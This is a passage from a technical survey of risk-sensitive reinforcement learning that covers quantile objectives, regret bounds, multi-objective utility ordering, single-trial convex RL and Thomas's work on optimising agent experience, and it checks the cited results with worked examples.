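The resulting policy depends on the state, the step and the reward so far. Gilbert and colleagues prove that an optimal deterministic policy of this form always exists. Unlike an agent with a limit on its variance, an agent that maximises a quantile therefore gains nothing by randomising if it keeps track of all three.

Without a record of its rewards so far, the agent can do much worse. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 5 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If it takes the sure 5 after a first reward of 5 and gambles after a first reward of 0, its total is at least 10 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so its median is 10. If it can't remember the first reward, the best median it can get is 5.

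An agent with a target plays safe when it is ahead and takes risks when it is behind, like the investor who commits to a plan for the mean and variance. Once the agent is certain to reach the target or certain to miss it, it is indifferent between all its actions. A delivery agent that can no longer arrive on time has no reason under this criterion to avoid a crash. A designer can use the mean to break such ties, but that brings back the need for numerical rewards.

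The search works with an ordinal quality measure, provided the agent keeps the record that determines the final grade. If the grades are bad, acceptable, good and excellent, the search needs two tests to find the best median grade. The agent also has to commit to its initial policy, because quantiles are not time-consistent.

### Carrying a quantile level

Li and colleagues replace the reward so far with a quantile level that changes after every transition. Let vₜ(s, q) be the highest quantile at level q that the agent can obtain for its remaining reward from state s. Suppose action a leads to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ. The best quantile after taking a is then

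max over q₁, …, qₙ of min over i of { rᵢ + vₜ₊₁(sᵢ, qᵢ) }, subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ q,

where the minimum leaves out any next state with qᵢ = 1.

One can think of q as an allowance for bad luck. An agent aiming for a median of 5 can fall short of 5 in just under half of all runs, and it divides this allowance among the possible next states. It ignores any next state to which it assigns a level of 1, and allows no shortfall in a state with a level of 0. The value it can secure is the lowest among the states it doesn't ignore.

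To solve this problem, Li and colleagues start with every level at 0 and keep raising the level of whichever next state has the lowest value, until the allowance runs out. In the order example, the state with the lowest value is the cancelled order, worth 0. Writing it off uses 0.4 of the allowance. For the median, 0.1 is left to spend on the other state, which has probability 0.6, so its level is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The two levels use up the allowance exactly:

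0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.

The agent therefore compares its options at level 1/6 when it learns that the order stands. The sure 5 has a quantile of 5. The risky option returns 0 with probability 0.3, which is more than 1/6, so its quantile is 0. The agent keeps the sure 5, as it planned. An agent that went back to level 0.5 would switch to the risky option.

The same calculation gives the best policy at every other level. Getting 10 instead of 5 when the order stands requires a level above 0.3 in that state, which corresponds to an overall level above 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The best quantile is 0 for levels up to 0.4, 5 for levels between 0.4 and 0.58, including 0.58, and 10 for levels above 0.58, where the agent takes the risky option.

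In the example with a first reward of 0 or 5, the agent can set its level to 0.2 after a 5, which makes it take the guaranteed 5 next, or to 0.8 after a 0, which makes it gamble. Li and colleagues say that, in general, a good start lowers the level and makes the agent conservative, while a bad start raises the level. They call the level a summary statistic of the history.

The formula can give the wrong median at boundaries. If the order fell through with probability exactly 0.5, writing off that branch would use the whole allowance and the formula would give 5, but the median, defined as the smallest value with a cumulative probability of at least 0.5, would be 0. The step-by-step procedure handles this case correctly.

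For numerical rewards, the two methods compute the same curve. Gilbert and colleagues find the best chance of exceeding a given total, while Li and colleagues find the best total for a given chance. Tracking the quantile level requires the value function at every level, because the agent may assign any level to a next state. One backward pass then gives the best quantiles at all levels.

With S states, A actions, H steps and whole-number rewards between −R and R, Li and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes on the order of A·S·H·max(RH, S) operations. That looks too low when an action can lead to many different states, because the procedure must go through each state's values. The amount of computation is still moderate, but fractional rewards can make the number of distinct totals grow exponentially with the horizon. Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing the values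 at a fixed set of levels, such as 10,000.

They also use the curve to judge the mean-optimal policy, by plotting its quantiles alongside the best achievable quantile at each level. If the two curves are close, they recommend the mean-optimal policy, since it gives up little at any level. If there is a wide gap at low levels, a cautious designer could gain by choosing a different policy. However, a single policy may not achieve the best quantile at every level. In the order example, the agent gets 5 at level 0.5 only with the sure option and 10 at level 0.6 only with the risky one.

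### When to start HIV treatment

Li and colleagues applied their method to the decision of when to start antiretroviral therapy for HIV. The therapy protects the immune system, but the model assumes that it also raises the long-term risk of heart disease. The patients in the model are women in the United States aged 20 to 90. Every six months, an untreated patient either waits or starts treatment, which she then continues for life. Her state consists of her age, her time on treatment and which of seven bands her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, falls into. The return is her remaining number of quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

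They computed policies for quantile levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three tend to delay treatment for patients who are older or have high CD4 counts, because older patients already have a higher risk of heart disease and those with high counts have less to gain. At higher levels, which represent less risk aversion, patients start sooner. For example, a 60-year-old woman with a CD4 count of 200 waits if she is risk-averse and starts treatment if she is less so.

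That comparison applies to women who begin planning at 60. A woman who chose level 0.5 at 20 would usually have a different level by 60, depending on how her health had developed.

Li and colleagues also simulated 50,000 lives under the mean-optimal policy for a 20-year-old with a CD4 count between 300 and 350. The resulting quantiles fell further short of the best achievable ones at high levels than at low levels, so the mean-optimal policy was already fairly close to what a cautious patient would want. They report that the computed policies were unstable near the boundary between waiting and starting, and that they don't know what conditions would guarantee a regular pattern. This is a serious drawback for a patient, because a small change in age or CD4 count could reverse the advice, and another small change could reverse it back.

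### A quantile of the total or a quantile at every step

The economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao took a different approach in 2019, with recursive quantile preferences. The agent keeps the same level throughout and applies the quantile to the value of the next step:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of the quantile at level q of { rₜ₊₁ + Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

With discounting, γ multiplies the second term. The objective is nested, so the agent never abandons its plan and needs to track only the state.

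The two approaches lead to different choices in the order example. The recursive agent evaluates the choice at level 0.5, so it takes the risky option, like any agent that maximises the nested median. The quantile MDP agent evaluates the choice at level 1/6 and keeps the sure 5.

Over a longer run, the recursive value can be far higher than the actual quantile. Suppose a job has ten stages, each fails with probability 0.09, and the job pays 100 if all ten succeed and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, no single stage is risky enough to lower the quantile, so the recursive value is 100. But the job succeeds only 39% of the time, so the quantile of the payment at level 0.1 is 0.

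The recursive value can also be far too low. Suppose each of ten steps gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The 0.1-quantile of each step's reward is 0, so the recursive value of the whole run is also 0. Yet the total reward is at least 6 in 97% of runs, and its 0.1-quantile is 6. The direction of the error depends on whether the run needs every step to succeed or can make up for a failure later.

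Li and colleagues compared the quantile MDP with the nested objective on a random walk along a chain of states with different rewards. At every level, the quantile MDP did at least as well as policies from the nested objective, as it must by construction. The nested objective could still produce useful cautious or ambitious policies, but the designer cannot tell from the chosen level which quantile of the total the policy is good for. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of the coefficient in exponential utility.

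This is a drawback of the recursive form only if the designer cares about the total. An economist describing how people save may find it more natural to assume that savers apply the same attitude to risk each year, without tracking how much bad luck they still have to allow for.

### Learning a quantile from sampled runs

All these methods assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it doesn't, one option is to adjust the policy by gradient steps. Suppose G has a smooth distribution with density f, and let m be its quantile at level q, so that P(G ≤ m) = q. A small change in the policy changes both the distribution and m, but P(G ≤ m) has to stay equal to q. Differentiating this condition gives

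∇m = −∇P(G ≤ x) / f(m), evaluated at x = m,

and the numerator comes from sampled runs by the usual formula,

∇P(G ≤ x) = E[1{G ≤ x} · ∇log P(τ)],

where 1{G ≤ x} is 1 for runs with a return of at most x and 0 for the others. The agent estimates m from a batch of runs and then makes the runs at or below it less probable. It can skip the division by f(m), which affects only the size of the step. The gradient uses each run's side of m and ignores its distance from m, so a single extreme return can't dominate the update.

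The target m moves whenever the policy changes. Gilbert and Weng address a similar problem with Quantile Q-learning, which they believe is the first reinforcement learning algorithm for the quantile criterion. They note that the problem would be relatively easy if the best quantile were known, and they update their estimate of it more slowly than their other estimates. If the target moves slowly enough, the agent has time to learn a good policy for its current value.

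Estimating a quantile takes many runs if few returns fall near it. With n runs, the standard error of the sample quantile at level q is about √(q(1 − q)/n) / f(m), where f(m) is the density of returns at the true quantile m. For normally distributed returns, the standard error is about 25% larger for the median than for the mean, and almost four times as large for the quantile at level 0.01. Estimates can be much worse when returns take only a few values. If a policy returns 10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0, the sample median is 0 instead of 10 about 46% of the time with 100 runs, and about 2% of the time with 10,000. The sample mean of 100 runs is usually within 0.5 of the true mean of 5.1.

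The gradient also provides little information when there are few distinct returns. In the order example, let x be the probability that the agent takes the sure 5 when the order stands. The median is 0 for x up to 4/9 and 5 above that, so its true gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. The agent can learn more by making runs at or below the current median less probable. At x = 0.2 the median is 0, and the agent learns to raise x because the sure 5 exceeds 0 more often. But when x passes 4/9, the median becomes 5, which only the risky option can exceed, so the agent lowers x again. As a result, x hovers around 4/9 and the median keeps jumping between 0 and 5. The search over targets has the same problem.

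Smoothing avoids the jumps. One way to smooth is to use random noise, as Litvin does. Another is to optimise the mean of a middle-ranked return in a small sample of runs, which changes smoothly with the policy.

### Regret and the lower-buffered quantile

A second option is to learn the transition probabilities and plan with them. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm of this kind with a guarantee. After each episode (one complete run), the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and considers all models within a margin of error around the estimate. It then follows the policy with the highest quantile under the most favourable of these models. This optimism leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions, and it stops choosing those that turn out badly.

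The guarantee bounds regret, the total difference, over all episodes, between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy in use. Over T episodes of H steps, the bound is of the order of (2/κ)ᴴ⁺¹ · H · √(SATH), ignoring logarithms, where κ measures how sensitive the problem's quantiles are. The bound grows only with √T, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. But the factor (2/κ)ᴴ⁺¹ grows exponentially with the horizon, and even if κ were 1, it would be 2,048 for ten steps.

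Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian remove the exponential dependence on the horizon in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, a preprint of August 2026. Their agent plans with a lower-buffered quantile, which averages the quantiles over a short interval below the intended level:

B(G) = (1/β) · (the integral of the quantiles of G over levels from q − β to q).

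With a buffer β close to 0, this is nearly the ordinary quantile. With β = q, it averages all quantiles from level 0 to level q, which is CVaR at α = q. The algorithm starts with β = q and slowly shrinks the buffer, so it first optimises CVaR and then moves towards the quantile as its estimates improve.

With the buffer, the objective changes gradually where the quantile would jump. In the earlier example, a policy returns 10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. If the probability of 0 rises from 0.49 to 0.5, the median drops from 10 to 0, but the buffered median with β = 0.05 drops only from 2 to 0. In general, an error in the return distribution changes the buffered quantile by at most 1/β times the area between the quantile curves with and without the error. A smaller buffer therefore makes the result more sensitive to errors, although it also keeps it closer to the intended objective.

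How small the buffer has to be depends on what the preprint calls the plateau. If a policy's quantile at level q is m, its plateau has width q − P(G < m), which is how far the level can fall without changing the quantile. Let ρ be the smallest width over all deterministic policies. If β is at most ρ, every policy's buffered quantile equals its ordinary quantile. In the order example, the sure 5 has a median of 5 and a 0.4 probability of returning less, so its plateau is 0.1 wide. The risky option has a median of 0 and a plateau 0.5 wide, so ρ = 0.1.

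With the buffer set to q/log(e + t) in episode t, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

H · exp(q/ρ) + (1/q) · H² · √(SAT),

again ignoring logarithms. The first term covers the episodes before the buffer has shrunk to ρ. In the order example there are about 146 of these. But if some policy falls short of its median with probability 0.49, then ρ is at most 0.01, and the buffer takes about 5 × 10²¹ episodes to shrink enough. Until then the bound says no more than that regret can't exceed its maximum.

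The exponential arises because the buffer shrinks so slowly. The preprint's general theorem allows any buffer that never grows, so one could use q/(1 + t)^¼ instead. With ρ = 0.01, this buffer would be small enough after about six million episodes, but the second term would grow as T^¾ instead of √T. If the designer knew ρ, the agent could use β = ρ from the start, which would eliminate the first term.

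### How the upper and lower bounds fit together

The preprint also proves a lower bound: every algorithm has regret of at least the order of (H/ρ) · √(AT) on some problem. The proof uses a problem in which only the first action matters. That action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 in each of the remaining H − 1 steps or to a state that gives no reward. One action leads to the state with no reward with probability q − ρ, and each of the others does so with probability q + ρ. At level q, the total reward therefore has a quantile of H − 1 under the better action and 0 under the others.

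To find the good action, the agent has to detect a difference of 2ρ between two probabilities, which takes about 1/ρ² trials of each action. If the objective is the mean, confusing two such similar actions hardly matters, because each mistake lowers the mean by only 2ρ(H − 1), whereas it lowers the quantile by H − 1.

The two bounds are consistent, although the lower bound multiplies √T by 1/ρ and ρ appears in the upper bound only in the first term, which doesn't grow with T. The full second term of the upper bound contains the factor log(e + T − 1)/q, which is one over the final buffer. While the first term dominates, it alone exceeds the largest possible regret. By the time it stops dominating, the buffer has shrunk to ρ or less, so the factor is at least 1/ρ.

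The lower bound looks too strong for very large T. It has regret growing at least as fast as √T for every T above a multiple of A/ρ², but its proof uses a problem in which the difference between the actions stays fixed at 2ρ. A standard bandit algorithm (one for repeated choices between actions with unknown payoffs) makes only about (A/ρ²) · log T mistakes in such a problem, so its regret eventually grows much more slowly than √T. The argument is sound when T is around A/ρ².

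In that case, for any number of episodes T, one can choose ρ of the order of √(A/T), so small that the agent can't reliably identify the good action in time. It then chooses wrongly in a fixed share of the episodes, and its regret is proportional to HT. Some algorithms for the mean have regret that grows with √T on all problems of a given size, but such a guarantee for a quantile has to depend on ρ, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

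### Exact evaluation and what the experiment tests

The preprint also proves that computing a quantile exactly is hard even when there is nothing to learn or decide. The proof uses a problem with two states and one action, so there is only one policy. At each step, the process enters each state with probability one half. The reward at step i is wᵢ in one state and zero in the other. The total reward G is therefore the sum of a random subset of w₁, …, wₙ, and P(G ≤ K) is the share of the 2ⁿ subsets whose sum is at most K.

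With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the eight subsets have sums of 0, 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13 and 16. The quantile at level 4.5/8 is 8, so at least five subsets have a sum of at most 8. The quantile at level 5.5/8 is 11, so fewer than six do. A fast way to compute quantiles would therefore give a fast way to count the subsets whose sums stay within a limit. Deciding whether at least M subsets do so is complete for PP, a class of problems that contains NP, so evaluating a quantile is PP-hard. Evaluating the buffered quantile is also PP-hard. The mean total is easy to compute because it is half the sum of the numbers.

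Level tracking still takes a moderate amount of computation when rewards are whole numbers of limited size. The hard cases need both rewards with many digits and a very precisely specified level. If an approximate level is enough, 10,000 simulated runs can estimate the cumulative probability at any given return with a standard error of at most 0.005.

The preprint's exact planner keeps every return distribution that the agent can achieve from each state, and the number of these distributions can grow exponentially. The experiment uses a simpler planner, which considers six candidate models and, for each state and step, keeps only the distribution of the action with the best buffered quantile. It uses the original level at every step. In the order example, it would take the risky option after learning that the order stands, and get a median of 0.

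In the experiment, a seller has ten decisions in which to sell an asset. The first offer is always 5, and up to nine more can follow, each a whole number from 0 to 24 with equal probability. The return is the accepted offer divided by 24. After 2,000 episodes, the cumulative shortfall in the median was 1.15 for the new algorithm, 9.13 for UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that maximises the mean, and 114.43 for Q-learning. At the 0.9 quantile, the new algorithm again did best, with 0.79 against 2.79 for UCBVI. These figures are averages over three runs and measure the shortfall from an approximate optimum found by a truncated search.

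That approximate optimum was too low for the median. A seller who holds out for at least 23 gets it with probability 1 − (23/25)⁹ ≈ 0.53, so the best median is at least 23. The policy displayed for the median, which comes from the run with the smallest final error, accepts an offer of 22 at the first decision and becomes less demanding later, so it ends with 23 or more in less than half of all episodes. A shortfall of one unit in every episode would add up to 2,000/24 ≈ 83 instead of 1.15. The comparison therefore shows that the new algorithm learned a policy with a median of about 22 faster than the others did, but it does not show that the algorithm found the best policy.

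At level 0.1 the difference is larger. Holding out for at least 19 succeeds with probability 1 − (19/25)⁹ ≈ 0.92, which gives a quantile of 19. The displayed policy accepts any first offer of 14 or more, and its quantile is at most 15. Because the simpler planner starts again from level 0.1 at each decision, it accepts a mediocre offer to avoid a bad outcome from that point on. A seller who tracked the level, or kept the target of 19 in mind, would wait for a better offer.

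## Judging one execution or the average of many, from 2013

An agent that maximises a quantile needs one number, or at least one grade, for each run. But many tasks have several goals, such as bringing a camp both food and water on a relief truck. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each run has a vector of returns X, with one entry per goal, and a utility function u turns a vector into a number. The designer has to decide whether to average the return vectors before applying u or to apply u to each run and average the utilities, a distinction that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues drew in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2013).

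### Utility of the average and average utility

The scalarised expected return, u(E[X]), is the utility of the average result. The expected scalarised return, E[u(X)], is the average utility of single runs. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies in opposite orders.

Suppose food is useless without water, so u(x, y) = min(x, y). One policy brings 10 units of food or 10 of water with equal chance, and another always brings 3 of each.

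| Policy | Average result | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Always (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The policy that alternates at random is better in the long run if every trip supplies the same warehouse and the goods don't spoil, but it never helps anyone if every trip supplies a different camp.

In an intermediate case, k trips supply one warehouse and u applies to the average delivery over those trips. The random policy scores 0 for one trip, 2.5 for two or three, 3.125 for four, 3.8 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. It beats a sure delivery of (3, 3) when k is at least four, but reaches 5 only in the limit.

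With a single goal and an increasing u, the utility of the average ranks policies as the mean does, so u has no effect on the choice. The average utility is the expected utility from the earlier sections, applied to a vector instead of a number. It satisfies the independence axiom, while the utility of the average can violate it. For example, a sure (10, 0) and a sure (0, 10) both have utility 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of (5, 5), which has utility 5.

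In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, a 2025 MODeM workshop paper, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues recommend the utility of the average when a policy's value comes from several executions, and the average utility when there is only one execution or every execution has to meet some standard. Their examples of the latter are rescue rovers, government budgets, medical treatments and the choice of a response to climate change.

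The number of executions matters less than whether a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another. A hospital may use the same treatment policy for thousands of patients, but one patient's good health does not compensate another for a side effect, so the average of the patients' individual utilities is still the right criterion.

Chouaki and colleagues also say that the average utility ensures more balanced performance within a single execution, but this depends on u. If u is the larger of the two entries, the random policy has an average utility of 10 and beats a sure (7, 7), whereas the sure (7, 7) is better under the utility of the average.

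### Learning to maximise the average utility

An agent that maximises the average utility may need to remember what it has received. Suppose the truck's first load is 10 units of food or 10 of water, at random, and the agent chooses the second load. If it remembers the first load, it can always choose the other kind and end with (10, 10), which has utility 10. If it doesn't, it makes the right choice only half the time, and its average utility is 5. Memory doesn't increase the utility of the average result here, because choosing the second load by coin toss gives an average of (10, 10).

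The algorithm of Chouaki and colleagues, MO-CDQN, therefore records the vector of returns so far. For each state and action, a neural network predicts a probability distribution over future return vectors, represented by probabilities on a fixed grid. To choose an action, the agent adds the returns so far to every grid point, applies u to each sum and averages the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It picks actions with higher averages more often. Training moves each predicted distribution towards the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

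The paper's rule for choosing actions adds the predicted returns to the past returns without discounting the prediction back to the start of the run, so it is exact only when there is no discounting. The size of the grid is a more practical limitation, because it grows exponentially with the number of goals. With 11 points per goal, the grid has 121 points for two goals and about 1.8 million for six.

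The only test with random outcomes is a small problem much like the truck example. One action leads to (3, 3) and the other to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and the utility is the product of the two entries. The network learned the distributions well, assigning probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 to the two equally likely outcomes. But the paper is inconsistent about the rewards for the first move. In the diagram they are zero, so the sure outcome is better, with a utility of 9 rather than 0. The learned outcomes of the random action are (11, 1) and (1, 11), which include an extra (1, 1) and have a utility of 11, higher than 9. So it's unclear which action the agent should have chosen.

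Chouaki and colleagues compared MO-CDQN with EUPG and MOCAC, which adjust a policy directly, and with a form of Q-learning designed for the product utility. Only the Q-learning method failed on the small problem. They conclude that a method based on learned values has to represent the whole distribution of return vectors, but the failure of one such method doesn't show this. As with any expected utility, an agent can learn the mean of u(X) without learning the distribution if its state includes the returns so far.

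In the first of two larger tests, the agent descends a binary tree of depth 7 and collects the reward at the leaf it reaches. The second is a treasure hunt in which a submarine crew must repay a debt by a deadline. If the treasure doesn't cover the debt, the crew goes to prison and receives a large fixed penalty. A crew that brings back twice the debt half the time and nothing otherwise would cover its debt on average but go to prison after half its trips.

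MO-CDQN found better policies than EUPG and MOCAC in both tests, with half as many training steps. But as described, neither environment involves chance, so a deterministic policy gets the same result every time and the same score under both criteria. The tests are evidence that the algorithm learns quickly, but they show little about how it handles random outcomes.

Chouaki and colleagues also trained one system for five utility functions at once. Five learners each propose an action, the system picks one at random, and all five learn from the result. On a version of the tree with two goals, the shared system had 500,000 training steps in total, while the separate MO-CDQN agents had 500,000 for each utility function and the other two methods had a million.

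| Utility | Shared system | Separate MO-CDQN | MOCAC | EUPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger entry | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Smaller entry | 0.481 | 0.479 | 0.285 | 0.471 |
| Product | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.135 | 0.296 |
| Weighted sum of sorted entries | 0.489 | 0.486 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| Minus squared weighted distance from an ideal | −4.51 | −4.33 | −4.38 | −4.35 |

The shared system did at least as well as every other method on three of the five utilities, and worst on the other two. These scores come from the best policy each method found in five repetitions. They suit a user who can train five times and keep the best result, but a user who will train only once can't tell from them what to expect.

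### Visit frequencies and the number of trials

The order of averaging also matters when the goal concerns how often the agent visits each state. Let d(s) be the share of one run that the agent spends in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. Convex reinforcement learning allows other functions F(d). To explore, an agent can maximise the entropy of d, which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. To imitate an expert, it can minimise the distance between d and the expert's frequencies.

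Most work in the field has applied F to the average frequencies. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that this assumes infinitely many trials, because the frequencies in a finite number of trials generally differ from their average. For n trials, the objective should be the mean of F(dₙ), where dₙ is the list of frequencies across the n trials. With one trial, this is E[F(d)], which is average utility with visit frequencies in place of returns.

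Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with a room on each side, and each run visits the corridor, a room, the corridor again and a room again. If the agent picks the room by coin toss each time, its average frequencies are 1/2 for the corridor and 1/4 for each room. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, the most the agent can achieve. But in half of all runs it enters the same room twice, and the entropy of such a run is 1 bit. The mean entropy of a single run is therefore 1.25 bits.

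The agent can do better by going left the first time and right the second, which gives 1.5 bits in every run. This requires a clock but no memory of what happened. If the first door instead opens at random and the agent chooses only the second, a clock no longer helps, and the agent has to remember which room it has seen. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that with discounted endless runs too, a policy that depends on time can beat every policy that doesn't, and a policy that depends on the history can beat every policy that depends only on the state and the time.

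Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for one trial with the best policy for infinitely many in three small problems: exploration, a choice between safe and risky investments, and imitation. They ran each policy 1,000 times. In the exploration problem, the policy for one trial visited all states equally often in every run. In the imitation problem, it matched the expert's frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3 exactly in every 12-step run, while the policy for infinitely many trials sometimes missed them. If each step were an independent draw with those probabilities, only 24% of runs would match exactly, with four visits to the first state and eight to the second.

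### How large the gap is

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from using the policy for infinitely many trials when there are only n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ) / n),

where S is the number of states, T is the length of a run and L limits how fast F can change with the frequencies. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many trials make it ten times smaller. It says very little about a single trial, however. With three states, six steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.1, it gives 138 for one trial, although the loss can never exceed 2. It drops below 2 only after about 4,700 trials.

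Mutti and colleagues also suggested that the difference fades when runs are endless. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that it persists with discounting. In the paper's example, the agent moves from its starting state to one of two others and stays there forever. State frequencies give more weight to early steps, and the agent tries to minimise the sum of their squares. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin and the discount factor is 0.9, the average frequencies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, which give a score of 0.415. In any single run, however, the frequencies are 0.1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the chosen state and 0 for the other, which give a score of 0.82.

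They also prove a lower bound for any given policy. If F curves upwards with strength at least c, the mean score over K trials exceeds the score of the average frequencies by at least

(c / 2K) · (the sum of the variances of the visit frequencies in one run).

In the example, c is 2 and the variances sum to 0.405, which is the difference between 0.82 and 0.415. With ten trials the difference is 0.0405. This difference in score need not lead the agent to a worse choice. Every policy here scores 0.82 in a single trial, so the coin toss is as good as any other.

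If the frequencies are plain long-run averages, the difference between one execution and the average of many disappears whenever a fixed policy always leads to the same group of recurring states, as it did for ergodic rewards. With discounting, chance events in the early steps keep the same weight however long the run continues, so the two can still differ.

In 2025, Santos and colleagues introduced a planner whose results show how much the choice of policy can matter. It extends the state with a running record of discounted visits, which turns the single-trial problem into an ordinary MDP with one cost at the end. At every step, the planner builds a search tree by simulating 4,000 possible futures from the current state and record, then picks an action. The table gives the mean cost of a single trial over ten runs (lower is better).

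| Task | Environment | Random policy | Best policy for infinitely many trials | Planner for one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | Frozen lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration | Mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | Small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation | Frozen lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
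| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation | Mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three cost functions | Small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

In all three larger exploration tasks, the planner's gain over the policy for infinitely many trials was larger than that policy's gain over random actions. The best possible policy may do better than the planner, which is approximate. The discount factor of 0.9 probably increases the planner's advantage, since the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight and luck has little time to even out.

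### Why the single-trial problem is harder

Mutti and colleagues solve the single-trial problem by including the whole history in the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues use a discounted record that is easier to update, but it does not reduce the number of states, because each record corresponds to exactly one history. They leave open whether similar results hold without discounting. For undiscounted runs of fixed length, counting the visits to each state is enough, because F depends only on the final counts. With three states and 100 steps, there are 5,151 possible sets of final counts but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of states.

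With many states, the problem is still NP-hard. Santos and colleagues prove this by encoding the puzzle of finding some numbers in a list that add up to a target. The agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to include it. The cost is the squared difference between the total of the included numbers and the target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the target is 7. An agent that includes each number with probability 7/16 has a mean total of exactly 7, so the cost computed from its average frequencies is 0. But no selection adds up to 7, and the mean cost of a single run under this policy is 24.1. Always choosing only the 8 gives a cost of 1. Averaging before computing the cost makes the puzzle easy because it lets the agent include a fraction of a number, which it can't do in any single run.

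### When the run is a whole learning process

So far, a run has been one execution of a fixed policy. A learning agent changes its policy as it goes, and its run can be its whole life. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, describes such a run with an agent-environment process, which repeats four steps:

- The environment's state Sₜ is drawn from a distribution that depends on the previous state and action.
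- The agent's perception Pₜ is a function of Sₜ.
- The agent's memory Mₜ is drawn from a distribution that depends on its previous memory and its present perception.
- The action Aₜ is a function of Mₜ.

"Memory" here means everything about the agent that affects later events, including its policy parameters and its estimates of future reward. The agent therefore learns in the third step, and the learning algorithm consists of the rules for the third and fourth steps. In a given environment, the algorithm determines a distribution over whole sequences of states, perceptions, memories and actions, just as a policy determines a distribution over ordinary runs.

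Thomas discusses measuring a learning algorithm's performance by its expected return per episode after endless learning, or by the sum of its expected returns over a fixed number of episodes. An algorithm that quickly reaches a return of 50 and stays there may have a higher sum over ten episodes than a slower one that eventually reaches 100, but the slower one has the higher return after endless learning.

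Thomas's main subject is a different, hypothetical quality measure, the quality of the agent's experiences. He explicitly assumes that AI agents have conscious experiences, that there is a need to improve them, and that processes in an AI agent that work like those behind human experiences produce similar experiences. He does not claim that the first assumption is true, but explores what would follow from it.

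Thomas defines two objectives, both functions of distributions rather than of one realised sequence. The performance objective depends on the distribution of the environment's states and the actions that reach the environment. The experience objective depends on the distribution of the agent's perceptions, memories and actions. Thomas notes that if each realised life has a quality, the experience objective can be the mean or median of that quality. More generally, it can be any function that assigns a number to the joint distribution, even one that does not score each life separately.

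A designer could combine the two objectives by maximising a weighted sum, by maximising one while keeping the other above a minimum, or by maximising performance and using experience only to break ties. The objectives could also use different statistics, such as the mean return for performance and the median return for experience.

### Statistics that depend on how numbers are encoded

Suppose the experience objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A designer adds a constant c to every reward, including those after an episode ends, as if it continued forever, and changes the algorithm to subtract c before learning. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the objective rises by c/(1 − γ) per episode. With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and 100 episodes, it rises by 1,000.

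Thomas shows that this change needs no physical alteration to the computer, because one can declare that the bits that stood for a reward of 5 now stand for 6. If experience depends only on what happens in the machine, an objective that changes with this relabelling measures the wrong thing. In the slides of a later talk, Thomas extends the argument to any objective that computes one real number from each life and then takes the mean, variance or median of those numbers, unless relabelling leaves each life's number unchanged.

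An increasing rescaling of the final scores leaves comparisons by median unchanged only if the same rescaling applies to all algorithms. If a change adds 1,000 to one algorithm's scores alone, or reverses the order of the scores, comparing medians becomes unreliable too.

Entropy and mutual information pass the test. Thomas proves that the entropy of a discrete variable doesn't change under relabelling, and neither does mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, such as how much a perception reveals about a later action. However, entropy doesn't depend on whether outcomes are good or bad. Equally likely rewards of 1 and 2 have the same entropy as equally likely rewards of −1 and −100.

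To pass the test and still separate good experiences from bad, a measure has to look at what a signal does in the agent. In the talk, Thomas suggests measuring how far learning reinforces behaviour, which one can express through ratios of action probabilities. Those ratios don't depend on the encoding. He says it is unclear how to define reinforcement in general, and he doesn't find a formalisation that satisfies him.

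The problem is less serious for performance, because the designer usually knows what the reward stands for. If the reward counts delivered parcels, relabelling 5 as 6 is an error.

### Comparing learning algorithms

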